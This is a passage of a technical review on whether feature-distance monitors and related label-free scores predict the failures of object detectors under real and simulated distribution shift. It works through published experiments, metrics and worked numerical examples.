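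If the curves differ, a monitor could use a separate curve for each type of corruption. The features trained by Becker and colleagues may make this possible, because corrupted images cluster by type in them even though the training used no type labels. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* instead groups conditions by their effect on the detector. Both approaches would need labelled images to measure how much each type or group lowers detection performance.

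## Comparisons across real sensors, scenes and datasets

Unlike simulated corruptions, changes in real conditions come with changes in scene. Night images often come from different streets and a different camera than day images, and they may contain fewer or smaller objects. These differences may affect the feature distance strongly, weakly or not at all.

Differences in traffic alone can make a detector perform better on images unlike its training data than on images like it. Suppose that by day a detector finds 95% of the objects in quiet scenes and 75% in crowded ones, and that darkness lowers both figures by 10 points. If 80% of the training images show crowded streets, average recall on daytime images with the same mix is 79%. On night images of which only 20% are crowded, it is 81%. The night images differ from the training data in both lighting and content, but recall is higher because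 fewer of them are crowded.

Labels can change between datasets too. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) corrected a collection of photographs of two types of landmine replica, with training images from Italy and out-of-distribution test images from the United States. The original labels swapped the two types' class numbers between the Italian and American images. Five YOLOv8 models trained on these labels had an average mAP (at an IoU threshold of 0.5) of 69% on Italian test images and 10% on American ones. Swapping the class numbers back, without changing the predictions, raised the American score to 35%. The labelling error therefore accounted for about 25 of the 59 percentage points that the detectors seemed to lose.

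Even in the corrected data, location, terrain, vegetation, light and viewpoint all differ between the two countries, and Lekhak and colleagues say their results cannot separate these effects. The share of test images that contain a mine also differs, from about 27% in the Italian data to 81% in the American data, which changes how many chances the detector has to raise a false alarm on empty ground.

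### Predicting mAP from the distance between datasets

A researcher can compare two conditions by averaging image-level distances or by computing one distance between two whole datasets. The best-known distance of the second kind is the Fréchet distance, which fits a Gaussian to the features of each dataset and compares the two:

$$d_F^2 = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

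FID, the Fréchet inception distance, is the version that uses features from the Inception image classifier, and researchers mostly use it to judge generated images. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. If the training features have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, a dataset with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a squared distance of 2. A dataset in which every image has the value 0 has a squared distance of 4, although each image lies at the training mean. A long recording of one ordinary road could therefore, as a whole, be far from the training data even if no single frame would trigger an alarm.

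*Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing the condition version of the monotonic hypothesis on real data. The researchers trained RetinaNet to detect cars on COCO and collected ten datasets that contain vehicles. They held out one dataset at a time and made 50 altered versions of each of the other nine, using edits such as brightness changes and rotation. They then fitted a line from Fréchet distance to mAP on these 450 altered sets and used it to predict the mAP on the held-out dataset. They computed the distance on features from the last stage of the detector's own backbone, so the result is directly relevant to feature-distance monitors.

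The paper's own method, box stability, switches off a random subset of the backbone features and measures how far the predicted boxes move. The table gives the error of both predictions in mAP points.

| Held-out dataset | True mAP | Error, Fréchet distance | Error, box stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 34.2 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| BDD100K | 31.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Cityscapes | 40.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 |
| DETRAC | 41.1 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
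| ExDark | 28.0 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| KITTI | 41.2 | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Self-driving | 30.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Roboflow | 32.8 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Udacity | 30.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Traffic | 25.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average | 33.6 | 7.0 | 2.2 |

An average error of 7.0 points is poor. Someone who ignored the images and always guessed the mean mAP of the other nine datasets would have been off by only 5.0 points. (This comparison somewhat favours the guess, because it uses scores on unaltered images, while the fitted line had to learn from altered ones.)

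The detector was trained on COCO but had a higher true mAP on Cityscapes, DETRAC and KITTI than on COCO itself, which may explain what went wrong. COCO's test images are almost certainly closer to its training images than traffic footage is, so the condition version probably fails for these three pairs. Predictions based on the Fréchet distance also had their largest errors on these three datasets, as expected if the fitted line predicted a low mAP at large distances.

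The distance did better on pedestrians. This time the detector was trained on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd photographs, where it also had its highest mAP, 33.5% against 11.8% to 26.7% on eight other datasets. The Fréchet predictions were off by 3.8 points on average, compared with 3.3 for box stability and 5.8 for guessing the mean of the other datasets. Distance from the training data is more likely to work when the training source is also the easiest source, and whether it is depends partly on luck. For three other detectors trained on vehicles, the Fréchet errors were between 7.4 and 8.7 points, the largest of the six methods each time.

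### When two datasets contain different things

A single distance between datasets mixes how the images look with what they contain. Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026) tried to separate the two in *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*. They wanted to predict which of several training sets would produce the best detector for a given target. In their study the detector changes and the target stays fixed, the reverse of monitoring, but both use the same kind of distance.

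Nam and colleagues compared 20 sets of aerial video frames with reference images from one collection of drone footage. Some sets came from the same collection and had a typical mix of scenes, some had a typical mix but came from other footage, and one came from the same collection but covered only a narrow range of content, such as a single dominant class. The researchers treat this as the correct order, from most to least useful. The table gives the average rank under each distance, where 1 is closest to the reference.

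| Distance | Same footage, typical mix | Other footage, typical mix | Same footage, narrow mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 2.75 | 12.50 | 6.50 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein, CLIP features | 6.75 | 1.50 | 10.75 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein, DINOv2 features | 5.00 | 5.25 | 13.25 |

FID ranks the narrow set ahead of the sets from other footage because the narrow set matches the reference in appearance, though not in content. Nam and colleagues call this appearance bias. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares the pattern of distances within one dataset with the pattern within the other. With CLIP features, it puts the narrow set last but ranks other footage ahead of the same footage, which they call distribution bias. Of the 16 standard distances, only Gromov–Wasserstein with DINOv2 features falls into their remaining category, "balanced". Its margin of 0.25 is an average over four reference sets, so it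 amounts to one place in one of the four rankings.

Appearance bias would matter for a monitor at rush hour. The camera, street and weather stay the same, so the distance stays small, even though the detector has to find many more small and half-hidden people.

The proposed remedy, Conditional-Composition Domain Match (CCDM), sorts images into groups by the number of objects and their typical size, and compares like with like. For a candidate set $C$ and a reference set $T$, it computes

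$$\text{CCDM}(C,T) = \sum_k w_k\, D(C_k,T_k) + D(C,T)\cdot \text{JSD}(p^C, p^T)$$

Here $D$ is any ordinary distance, $C_k$ and $T_k$ are the images in group $k$, and $w_k$ is that group's share of the reference set. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two sets differ in the share $p$ of their images in each group. Suppose half the reference images are crowded and half are quiet, and the distance is 4 in the crowded group and 2 in the quiet group, so the first term is 3. If 90% of the candidate images are crowded and the overall distance is 5, the JSD is about 0.10 and the penalty adds 0.5.

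Nam and colleagues then trained a YOLOv8 detector on each of 20 sets for COCO and 19 for drone images, nearly all of them synthetic. The best version of CCDM, which was different for each dataset, had Spearman correlations with mAP of 0.98 on COCO and 0.96 on the drone images. A positive value means that closer sets trained better detectors. FID had correlations of 0.91 and 0.89, and the best ordinary distance had 0.95 on both, so CCDM's gain over it was small.

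These correlations are also less impressive than they look. The synthetic COCO sets fall into three groups by one image-generator setting, and the groups' mAP ranges do not overlap. A distance that ranked the two real sets first and the three groups in the correct order, but was otherwise random, would have an average correlation of about 0.92. Severity caused the same problem in the corruption experiments. All the synthetic sets for one target also share the same layouts, so this test provides little evidence about changes in content. Gromov–Wasserstein with DINOv2 features, the one "balanced" distance, had a correlation of −0.38 on the drone images.

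Grouping could still help a monitor, but the monitor would have to count objects without labels. When Nam and colleagues used a detector to count the objects in the reference images, the correlation on COCO fell only from 0.98 to 0.94. Those were ordinary photographs, but in dense fog, when monitoring matters most, a detector that misses most pedestrians would put a crowded street in the group with few objects and make the comparison wrong.

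### Features from a separate network

A monitor can use features from a network other than the one it monitors. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) used features from four large networks trained on broad collections of images: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO. The study summarised the features of the Cityscapes training images in five ways, including average cosine similarity, Gaussian mixtures and normalizing flows. It tested the resulting scores on simulated fog, rain and lens flare, on real fog, night, rain and snow, and on images with real or synthetic unexpected objects.

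Such a monitor works even when the manufacturer keeps the detector's internals secret. However, its features describe only the image, so it cannot reveal an error in how the detector processes an ordinary scene.

The monitors' ability to reject altered images ranged from perfect to nearly useless. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary Cityscapes images, Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow accepted none of the images with dense simulated fog and 2% of those with synthetic objects. DINOv2 with a Gaussian mixture accepted 92% of the images with light simulated fog. The density model mattered as much as the network. Replacing Grounding DINO's flow with cosine similarity to the mean training vector raised the share of synthetic-object images accepted from 2% to 82%.

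The ranking of real conditions also depended on the network. With normalizing flows, the monitor accepted 2% of night images and 35% of rain images when it used Grounding DINO, and 23% and 22% when it used CLIP. Of the four real conditions, night was the easiest to recognise with Grounding DINO and the hardest with CLIP. As with the two versions of Becker and colleagues' monitor, at most one of these rankings can match how hard the conditions are for a given detector. Keser and colleagues do not report performance for each condition either.

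These scores do not apply to monitors that use the protected network's own features. Keser and colleagues also computed a nearest-neighbour distance in the features of a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. Its AUROC was 57% for dense simulated fog and 42% for simulated rain, so rainy images tended to lie slightly closer to the training data than ordinary ones. That could be harmless if the network segments rainy images well, but the experiment did not test this.

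Their last experiment did measure performance. They trained three segmentation networks on Cityscapes, ran them on the Indian Driving Dataset, and removed the images that the Grounding DINO monitor scored as least like Cityscapes. The table shows the mean IoU on the remaining images.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Closest 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
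| Closest 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Closest 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Performance rises at every step for all three networks, which is good evidence that distance carries some information about errors on real images. The effect is modest, because rejecting three quarters of the images gains only 4 to 6 points. Mean IoU is only roughly an average over images, but if it were exactly one, as recall is, the rejected three quarters would score about 42% with ResNet-50, against 49% for the accepted quarter. Many rejected images must have been about as easy as the accepted ones. The experiment does not include a comparison with rejection by the networks' own confidence, so it does not show whether the extra network is worth running.

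### One shift, 35 different losses

A separate network gives an image the same distance whichever detector the monitor protects. The landmine data show how much this leaves out. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detectors from nine families on the same Italian images and tested them on both countries. These six cover the range (mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5):

| Detector | Italy | United States | Points lost |
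|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR, large | 88.0% | 79.9% | 8.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 86.5% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| D-FINE, large | 77.7% | 56.9% | 20.8 |
| YOLOv12, small | 90.8% | 47.0% | 43.8 |
| RT-DETR, extra large | 78.8% | 18.7% | 60.1 |
| YOLO26, nano | 87.4% | 23.5% | 63.9 |

To examine the shift independently of the detectors, Lekhak and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet to extract features from 3,000 images from each country. They plotted the features with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. The two countries formed largely separate clouds. Any distance between those clouds would be the same for every detector, but the detectors' losses ranged from 8 to 64 points. A detector's score in Italy does not determine its loss either, because YOLOv12 small had the best Italian score of all 35 and then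 lost 44 points.

This is consistent with the monotonic hypothesis, which compares conditions for one detector. But it means that a detector-independent distance cannot predict the size of a particular detector's loss, and that an alarm threshold chosen for one detector may be badly wrong for its replacement. Distances in each detector's own features might follow the losses more closely, but the study does not compute them.

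### Distant but easy images

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* compares a distance in the model's features with accuracy. The models classify radar images of targets into ten classes, so the evidence about detectors is indirect. Training on simulated radar images with heavy random noise helped them generalise to real ones. The monitor used an image's distance to its single nearest neighbour among noisy simulated images, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of images from that source.

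The researchers trained 50 models and examined four of them closely. The table compares simulated images without the added noise with measured images from a real radar.

| Model | Simulated: flagged | Simulated: accuracy | Measured: flagged | Measured: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 98.4% | 30% | 69.0% |
| B | 92% | 91.0% | 30% | 79.9% |
| C | 48% | 99.1% | 16% | 81.1% |
| D | 91% | 93.5% | 32% | 87.2% |

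All four models are more accurate on the dataset that triggers more alarms, probably because removing the noise makes an image both unusual and easier. Something similar could happen with detectors, since developers often train them on altered images. If the monitor's builder stores the features of those altered images, ordinary photographs may appear distant even though the detector performs well on them.

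A third dataset contained 114 real radar images taken from a steeper angle. The monitor flagged 82% to 96% of them, and accuracy was lower than on the other measured images, as the hypothesis predicts. But accuracy ranged from 26% for model A to 81% for model D, even though model D had the highest share of flagged images.

Distance predicted performance much better within the main set of measured images. Model A was right on 76% of the images that the monitor accepted and 52% of those that it flagged. Model D was right on 92% and 78%, and models B and C showed the same pattern. On the simulated images, model A was almost equally accurate on accepted and flagged images (98.9% and 98.2%), and model B was less accurate on accepted images (83%) than on flagged ones (92%). *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* concludes that out-of-distribution detection is not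 a good proxy for performance. That conclusion is fair for comparisons between datasets, but the paper's results on the measured images are more favourable to distance than it suggests.

### How well label-free scores rank accuracy

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, ran a much larger comparison, also on classifiers. They tested ten scores meant to predict accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the scores use the model's outputs, such as its confidence or its agreement with other models, rather than distance from the training data. For each dataset, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy across the models. This tests whether a score can pick the best model for one dataset, which is a different task from ranking conditions for one model.

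The scores did well on synthetic corruptions but much worse on most natural shifts, so corruption tests are easier for a monitor to pass. The average correlation was 0.75 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where nine of the ten scores had correlations above 0.7. On two collections of wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the averages were 0.33 and 0.16, and no score had a correlation above 0.7. On a difficult subgroup of chest X-rays, the average was −0.25. The one clear exception was NICO++, where mainly the backgrounds change and the average was 0.71. One of the ten scores was reversed on most datasets, which lowers these averages.

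In one of the failures, the distance tended to be larger for more accurate models. Confidence optimal transport measures how far the mix of predicted classes is from the mix in the validation data, and predicts lower accuracy when they are further apart. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.98 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but −0.92 on a test set made up only of photographs of blond men. The task was to recognise blond hair, and most people in the training data are not blond. A model that gets every photograph right predicts "blond" every time, which is far from the usual mix. The method therefore predicts lower accuracy for it than for a model that wrongly labels most of the men dark-haired, because that model's predictions are closer to the usual mix.

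The choice of Spearman correlation matters for results like these. A common alternative is R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line explains. Yu and colleagues give three cases in which it misleads:

- A few models with very low accuracy produced an R² of 0.91, although the Spearman correlation was only 0.48.
- A score that ranked models almost in reverse had an R² of 0.88 and a Spearman correlation of −0.91. R² cannot be negative here, so it hides the direction of the relation.
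- A score with a curved but mostly rising relation to accuracy had an R² of 0.48 and a Spearman correlation of 0.79.

The second case is the most serious for the monotonic hypothesis, which is a claim about direction. R² doesn't show direction, so a study that reports only R² could present a strong relationship in the opposite direction as support for the hypothesis.

### Estimating mAP from the boxes

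For detectors, the most accurate label-free estimates so far come from the predicted boxes. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, use the candidate boxes that a detector normally throws away. Most detectors thin out their overlapping proposals with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box in each cluster and discards the others. The method, PCR, computes two numbers from the discarded boxes and fits a line from them to mAP:

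1. Reliability is high when confident candidates surround the confident final boxes. It goes with higher mAP, because the detector has recognised the same object many times over.
2. Consistency looks at the final boxes with low confidence and measures how well they coincide with their merged candidates. It goes with *lower* mAP, because the detector keeps returning to a place where there is probably no object.

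PCR's average error across four detectors and two ways of fitting the line was 4.6 points of mAP for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians. Box stability's average errors in the same tests were 6.9 and 6.2. Yoo and colleagues argue that measuring covariate shift alone is not enough for object detection, because object size, occlusion and clutter also affect performance. They did not test a feature distance, but the Fréchet results for vehicles support their argument.

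Their experiments also show that a relation fitted to corruptions can transfer poorly to real data. When they fitted the line on images with edits such as brightness changes and rotation, the average error on the real vehicle datasets was 3.5 points for PCR and 4.9 for box stability. When they fitted it on images corrupted with noise, blur, weather effects and compression at five severities, the errors on the same datasets rose to 5.7 and 9.0. Some of the corrupted sets have an mAP near zero, whereas the real vehicle datasets lie between about 25% and 41%. Including such low values in the fit may make the line less accurate in the range of the real datasets.

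In a related approach, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) check whether a detector draws the same boxes on several altered copies of an image (*Cumulative Consensus Score*). They report over 90% agreement between their score and label-based measures, including the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

All these methods need boxes, so they are weakest where the detector finds nothing. Yang and colleagues warn that box stability may stop tracking mAP when mAP falls to 1% or 2%, because too many objects have no box to compare. Their estimates were good with more than about 50 test images, but box stability correlated only weakly with accuracy on single images.

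## Frame-by-frame tests: does distance pick out the images the detector gets wrong?

A monitor in a moving vehicle has to judge each frame, so ranking fog above rain on average is not enough. To test this, researchers run the detector on labelled frames, mark each frame as a failure or a success, and check whether the failures have larger distances. They usually report the AUROC, with failed frames as the positive class. This test is stricter than comparing averages because the monotonic hypothesis can hold across conditions but fail for individual images.

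### Errors as the target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for judging monitors this way in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They contend that OOD detection is only a stand-in for the real task, out-of-model-scope detection, which means rejecting wrong outputs. The same monitors can be used for both tasks, and only the evaluation changes.

One of their reasons is that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. One could call the images OOD from any of these steps onward, but whether the classifier labels a given image correctly is much less open to dispute.

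Their main experiment measures how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch, where perfect means that it rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image. Such a detector would miss the errors that the classifier makes on ID images. In the brightness figures, the classifier makes 630 errors on 10,000 original images and 1,960 on the same images after the first brightening step. Rejecting all the brightened images and none of the originals would catch 1,960 of the 2,590 errors, or 76%. It would also reject 8,040 images that the classifier gets right, so 80% of the alarms would be false.

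Guérin and colleagues repeated this calculation for 27 OOD datasets and two networks. The datasets contained new classes, altered images (brightness, blur and pixelation) or adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool the classifier. Even for new classes, where the classifier is always wrong on the OOD images, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. It was lower for the other two kinds. Every alarm was justified for new classes, but this would not hold for an object detector, which can handle an unfamiliar object correctly by drawing no box.

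They also compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance and box abstraction, and the results for catching errors differed from those for catching OOD images. Box abstraction, for instance, caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD images. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

Guérin and colleagues recommend fitting monitors only to training images that the model gets right. One of their classifiers misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these were outliers in feature space that stretched the recorded ranges. With such images left out, box abstraction caught an average of 77% of errors, up from 75%, while precision stayed at about 68%. All of these experiments used classifiers, but later studies of detectors have adopted the practice.

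### What counts as a failed frame

A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but a detector can find nine people out of ten. Someone has to decide whether that frame failed, and the decision can change the result completely. Here are six invented frames:

| Frame | Distance | People found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| B | 2 | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| C | 3 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| D | 4 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
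| E | 5 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| F | 6 | 0 of 1 | 0% |

If one missed person makes a frame a failure, A, C, E and F are failures. The failure has the larger distance in five of the eight failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 62.5%. If a frame fails only when recall is below 80%, only E and F are failures, and the AUROC is 100%. Suppose the box in frame B has an IoU of 0.6 with the real person. Raising the overlap limit from 0.5 to 0.7 makes B a failure too, and under the one-missed-person rule the AUROC drops to 40%. The distances and the predicted boxes are the same in all three cases.

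Setting a minimum mAP for each frame is another option, but Keser and Knoll reject it because averaging over classes can hide a missed object. Suppose a frame contains ten cars and two pedestrians, and the detector finds all the cars and one pedestrian, with no false boxes. The average precision is 100% for cars and 50% for pedestrians, so the mAP is 75%. The frame would pass a minimum of 70% even though the detector missed a pedestrian.

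### Missed people in photographs

Zimmermann and colleagues tested three standard feature distances against a monitor trained on failures. They count their detector, YOLOv8l, as failing on a photograph if any person in it lacks a matching box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.5. The test set has 2,693 COCO photographs showing 10,777 people, of whom the detector finds 64.3%.

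Each monitor rejects the photographs it scores as unsafe. The test then measures the detector's recall on people in the remaining photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues set each monitor's threshold on a separate set of COCO images so that it rejected 5% of the safe photographs, meaning those where the detector finds everyone. Rejecting photographs at random would leave recall unchanged on average.

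They then applied the same thresholds to *COCO-O* (2023), a benchmark of COCO's object classes in six unusual settings, or domains. Its designers chose domains that preserve less and less of an object's colour, texture and shape. The table lists the domains in that order, from photographs in rain, snow and fog to sketches, and gives recall in percent.

| Images | No monitor | Nearest neighbours | Gram matrices | ViM residual | Trained monitor |
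|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 84.5 |
| Weather | 66.1 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 71.4 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 32.8 | 31.0 | 32.3 | 36.2 |
| Handicrafts | 31.5 | 38.5 | 31.5 | 34.5 | 37.0 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 14.3 | 13.2 | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 10.1 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 32.7 | 26.0 | 34.1 | 29.5 |
| Average of the six domains | 29.1 | 32.8 | 29.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |

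The three distances barely predict which ordinary COCO photographs the detector gets wrong, so in-distribution photographs give almost no support to the image version of the hypothesis. The distances raise recall by about one point, and their AUROCs for failed photographs are 52.5% to 54.3%, compared with 92.9% for the trained monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues expected this, since a photograph can resemble the training data and still contain a person the detector misses.

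Distance does better in the unusual domains, where the average AUROC of the nearest-neighbour distance rises to 68.9%. The nearest-neighbour gate raises average recall by 3.7 points and the trained monitor raises it by 5.1, but distance does best on handicrafts and sketches. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that in such extreme styles, distance from the training data does correlate with failure.

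The recall figures understate the trained monitor's advantage over the distances, because they reflect only one threshold. The trained monitor's average AUROC on the unusual domains is 80.3%, 11 points higher than that of nearest neighbours. A threshold that rejects 5% of safe COCO photographs may also reject far more than 5% of safe sketches, since nearly every sketch is unlike a photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images each gate accepts, so ViM's lead on sketches could come from ranking them well or from accepting only a few easy ones.

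The recall figures limit how many people the images accepted by each gate can contain. On COCO, the detector finds about 6,930 people in total. If it finds 84.5% of the people in the accepted photographs, those photographs contain at most 6,930 / 0.845, or about 8,200 people. The trained monitor therefore rejects photographs containing at least 24% of all the people in the test set. By the same reasoning, the ViM gate rejects sketches containing at least 27% of all the people drawn. Both shares could be much higher.

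None of these gates would make the detector safe to use on the harder domains. Even after the best gate, the detector misses about two thirds of the people in the accepted sketches. (The conclusion of the paper gives a recall of about 85% for both familiar and new domains, but its own results show 34.2% for the new ones.)

In the rows without a monitor, recall is slightly higher in bad weather than on ordinary COCO photographs. It is also higher on sketches than on cartoons or tattoos, although *COCO-O* describes sketches as the hardest domain. One possible reason is that the domains use different pictures, which may show larger or fewer people. The weather photographs probably lie further from the training data than ordinary ones, and if so, their higher recall also contradicts the condition version of the hypothesis.

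### Where the trained monitor gets its advantage

The trained monitor, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction, compares the detector's features with those of DINO, one of the general-purpose image networks described earlier. Neither network changes during training. For each image, the monitor works as follows:

1. It combines the detector's three neck maps into one map of 80 × 80 cells and cuts this into patches of 4 × 4 cells.
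2. Attention layers update the patches using DINO's description of the whole image, a vector of 768 numbers.
3. Two small networks turn the updated patches and the DINO vector into vectors of 64 numbers each.
4. The monitor computes the cosine similarity $s$ of the two vectors and raises an alarm if $s$ is below 0.843.

Training uses about 58,000 COCO photographs labelled safe or unsafe, and treats $(1-s)/2$ as the probability that the detector has missed someone. This pushes $s$ towards 1 for safe photographs and towards −1 for unsafe ones. The threshold of 0.843 corresponds to about an 8% probability of a missed person.

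The design is also meant to raise an alarm by default. Two random vectors of 64 numbers have a cosine similarity near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.125, so their similarity almost never reaches 0.843. If an unfamiliar image disrupts either vector, the two should stop matching. The results on sketches suggest this works only partly.

The comparison with the distances is uneven, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because the trained monitor learns from labelled failures. Their other variants help to show where its gain comes from. A small network trained on the same labels, but with only DINO's features, reached a recall of 69.1% on COCO and 30.0% on the unusual domains. A variant that used both sets of features, but replaced the cosine comparison with an ordinary output layer, reached 83.7% and 34.2%. The cosine comparison therefore adds little, and most of the gain on COCO comes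 from training with labels on features that include the detector's own. Those features apparently contain a lot of information about failures that is not captured by distance from the training data.

Some of that information may be just the number of people, since the detector is more likely to fail on crowded photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues do not compare their monitor with a count of the detector's boxes, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from crowding.

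### Missed road users in laser scans

A fairer comparison uses the same features for the distance and the trained monitor. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) does this for CenterPoint, which detects objects in three-dimensional laser scans from a vehicle. It uses data from nuScenes, a collection of short driving scenes.

A frame fails if CenterPoint misses any road user in a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side. A road user counts as found if the detector predicts an object of the same class within 3 metres of its centre. By this rule, 918 of the 6,019 test frames (15%) fail.

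For each of 640 channels in three layers, Yatbaz and colleagues record the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles over all cells. This gives 3,200 numbers per frame. The distance monitor computes the mean squared distance from a frame to the 50 nearest failure-free training frames. The trained monitors learn from labelled failures, using one frame or four consecutive frames spanning 1.5 seconds. In the table, failures are the positive class.

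| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 43.6% | 95.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.7% | 87.4% |
| Trained, one frame | 67.9% | 82.6% |
| Trained, four frames | 69.2% | 82.7% |
| Trained, four frames, backbone layers only | 70.4% | 75.9% |

The distance picks out failures better than guessing, even on data from the same source as the training data, where the distances in the COCO test had almost no effect. It also does better than confidence, which Yatbaz and colleagues measure by the highest score in the frame. Frames with failures tend to have higher top scores, probably because they contain more objects. Crowding may also raise the distance, and so help it pick out failures, since crowded frames could have unusual features.

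With the same features, training on failures adds about 6 points of AUROC. The best version adds another 2.5 by using four frames and leaving out the neck features, the least informative of the three layers. The advantage is much smaller than on COCO, where the trained monitor was almost 39 points ahead of the best distance. The COCO monitor is a larger network that keeps the spatial layout of the features and also uses DINO. The detectors, sensors and definitions of failure also differ.

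At their chosen thresholds, the nearest-neighbour distance and the best trained monitor both catch 66.1% of the failures (for the trained monitor, this is an average over three training runs). The distance also flags 50.5% of the successful frames, and the trained monitor flags 37.0%. The distance catches 607 failures and raises 2,576 false alarms, so 19% of its alarms are correct, compared with 15% for an alarm that fired at random.

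A safety engineer would probably want to catch far more than two thirds of the failures, but all of these monitors become impractical at that level. Catching 95% of failures requires flagging 89% of all frames with the distance, or 79% with the best trained monitor. At 99%, the false-alarm rate is between 91.9% and 94.6%, so even the best configuration barely distinguishes failures from other frames. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that their monitor should supplement other evidence, not serve as a safety mechanism by itself.

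In one side experiment, they varied the matching limit between 1 and 4 metres. A stricter limit raised the AUROC but left the false-alarm rate at 95% roughly the same, so the definition of failure matters here too. In another, they trained the four-frame monitor to predict whether the detector would fail half a second later. Its AUROC was 69.7%, about the same as for the current frame. The features may contain early signs of failure, or difficult scenes may simply stay difficult for a while.

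### Counting what an alarm gains and costs

The AUROC does not show how many errors remain once the monitor is in use, or how much useful output it throws away. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures for this purpose. In their general form, these compare the expected safety and progress of the whole system with and without the monitor. Dario and colleagues use a simpler version that counts images. For $n$ images,

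$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{wrong and flagged}}{n}, \qquad \text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{n},$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{right and flagged}}{n}$$

where "wrong" and "right" refer to the detector's output. Suppose the detector is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and the monitor flags 5 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80. The safety gain is 0.05, the residual hazard is 0.15, and the availability cost is 0.10.

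The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's error rate, here 0.20, so a large safety gain may just mean that the detector makes many errors. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate gives the share of errors caught (25% in the example), which is a better way to compare monitors across conditions. Since the monitor flags 15% of the images, flagging at random would catch 15% of the errors on average.

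Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues tested a monitor that looked for anomalies in a classifier's own features, using CIFAR-10 images with changes in lighting. It did no better than flagging the same number of images at random. Its safety gain was 0.074, its residual hazard 0.251 and its availability cost 0.154, which means that it flagged 22.8% of the images and caught 22.8% of the errors. The same method did slightly better with features from a separate network trained only to reproduce images, flagging 49% of the images and catching 57% of the errors.

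Dario and colleagues apply the three measures to their runway detector and the two monitors described earlier, neither of which is an ordinary feature distance. One checks four image properties, and the other uses recorded ranges of the detector's last internal values, collected only from correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. These shares follow from the reported safety gains and costs:

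| Test images | Detector wrong | Image properties: flagged | Image properties: errors caught | Internal ranges: flagged | Internal ranges: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 19% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Fog, high severity | 29% | 95% | 96% | 17% | 27% |
| Frosted blur, medium severity | 39% | 19% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Gaussian noise, low severity | 32% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 12% |
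| Gaussian noise, high severity | 82% | 100% | 100% | 13% | 6% |

On the original images and in fog, the internal ranges catch clearly more errors than random flagging. In heavy noise they catch fewer than half as many, probably because this monitor checks the values behind each predicted box and has nothing to check when noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box.

The image-property monitor shows almost the opposite pattern. It rejects nearly every noisy image, so it catches all the errors but also discards the 68% of mildly noisy images that the detector gets right. Under medium frosted blur, the detector's error rate nearly doubles, but the monitor does no better than chance, evidently because this blur changes the four properties very little.

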